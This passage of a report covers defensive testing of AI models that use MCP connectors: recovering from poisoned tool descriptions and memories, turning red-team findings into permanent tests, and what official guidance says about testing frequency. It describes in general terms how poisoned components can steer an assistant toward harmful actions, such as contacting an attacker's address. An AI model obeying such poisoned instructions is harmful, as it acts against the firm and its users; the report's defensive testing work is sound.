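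3. Load the last approved version from the firm's own records and check its fingerprint. If the connector runs on a supplier's server, the firm can restore the old description but not the old code, so the connector may have to stay off.
4. Remove anything the poisoned version left behind, such as memories or changed settings. Replace any passwords and access keys that it could have read.
5. Repeat the failed test on the restored system, along with some ordinary tasks to make sure the assistant still works.
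6. Search the inventory for other assistants that use the same component.

Deleting the original memory does not remove any later entries that came from it. Restoring a copy of the store from before the incident removes those too, but employees lose everything useful the assistant has learned since.

If the restored version fails the same test, it may have been poisoned when the firm approved it, or the cause may be another component or the model. If the approved version was poisoned, the firm has to go back to a point before it installed the component and check what the assistant has done since then.

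### Turning a failure into a permanent test

OWASP wants each finding to include the steps for reproducing it and how often they worked. The firm can use that record to build a permanent test, replacing the attacker's address with a test mailbox and the harmful action with a harmless one. The test should fail on the poisoned version and pass on the repaired one. If it passes on both, it does not detect the problem.

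The number of runs depends on how often the failure occurred. Five runs give about a 97% chance of detecting a flaw that appears half the time, but detecting rarer flaws takes many more. If the fix is a rule that ordinary software enforces, the firm can test the rule directly.

Permanent tests show whether an old problem has returned. Over time they measure security less well, because developers patch or train against the attacks in them. A firm should keep adding new attacks, and should reword old ones in case a fix blocks only the original wording. OWASP advises keeping a separate record of attacks whose risk the firm has accepted, because the firm may no longer accept that risk after the assistant gains a new tool.

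### Official requirements and advice

Official guidance calls for repeated testing but leaves most of the timetable to the operator. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, recommends "regular" red-teaming, continuous evaluation, and a list of permitted tools and versions that firms regularly verify. It does not specify "regular" in days or weeks. The NSA, which contributed to the joint guidance, also gives no interval for the "periodic" scans in its own document on MCP. Both documents are advice, so ignoring them does not in itself break a rule.

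ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard based on a British government code of practice, may be the most specific official text on when to test. The trade publication AI News reports that the standard treats a major update as a new version, which requires new security testing. Operators must also analyse their logs for gradual changes in behaviour that could indicate a breach. These requirements apply to firms that claim to follow the standard, which is not normally binding unless a law or contract makes it so.

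AI News gives retraining a model on new data as its example of a major update. Adding a sentence to a tool description is a far smaller edit, but it can change what an assistant does just as much. A firm that tests only after major updates could miss most of the changes in its instruction layer.

The US standards agency NIST is still writing detailed controls for this kind of system, in the form of "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists planned overlays for language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. So far it offers only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, such as fraud detectors. The project's name changed that month because an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with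 "super intelligence".

The Cloud Security Alliance's control guidelines for application providers call for a review of audit policies at least once a year, or after a significant change. But this review covers the documents that govern audits, so a firm could comply without testing any connectors.

OWASP's minimum is a test before each deployment, but it gives more guidance on coverage. It advises testers to decide in advance which parts of the system to test, how thoroughly and with how many attacks, and to report anything they left out as a finding. The firm with 50 connectors, for example, could report that 30 have not had a full test since the last model update. OWASP's separate list of the ten main MCP risks, which is still in beta and has tool poisoning in third place, can help testers find gaps.

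### Practice, and whether frequent testing works

What firms do may be far from what guidance says they should do. The NSA reports that, in real deployments, many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational details, and many have no authentication. It gives no percentages, so we know these weaknesses are common but not how common. A firm without detailed logs could not run most of the behavioural tests in this timetable, because it would not know which tool calls the assistant had made.

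The case for frequent testing rests mainly on arithmetic like that above. A nightly check detects a visible change sooner than a weekly one. But the firm may not have fewer incidents, because the harm might occur within minutes or come from a component poisoned before approval. The NSA based its advice on the MCP specification, existing implementations and known problems, not on a comparison of firms that test at different rates.

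Such a comparison would be difficult. Firms that test more often will probably find more incidents, so they could appear less secure than firms that never look. They may also have larger security teams and stricter permissions, which would reduce harm however often they test. A fair study would have to compare similar firms and count incidents the same way at each, preferably using an outside investigator.

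The tests are also unreliable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. They advise firms to start with low-risk tasks and plan for agents to behave unexpectedly. For a firm with a limited budget, checking text before every use and restricting what the assistant can do are therefore better things to fund first than thousands of nightly behavioural tests.
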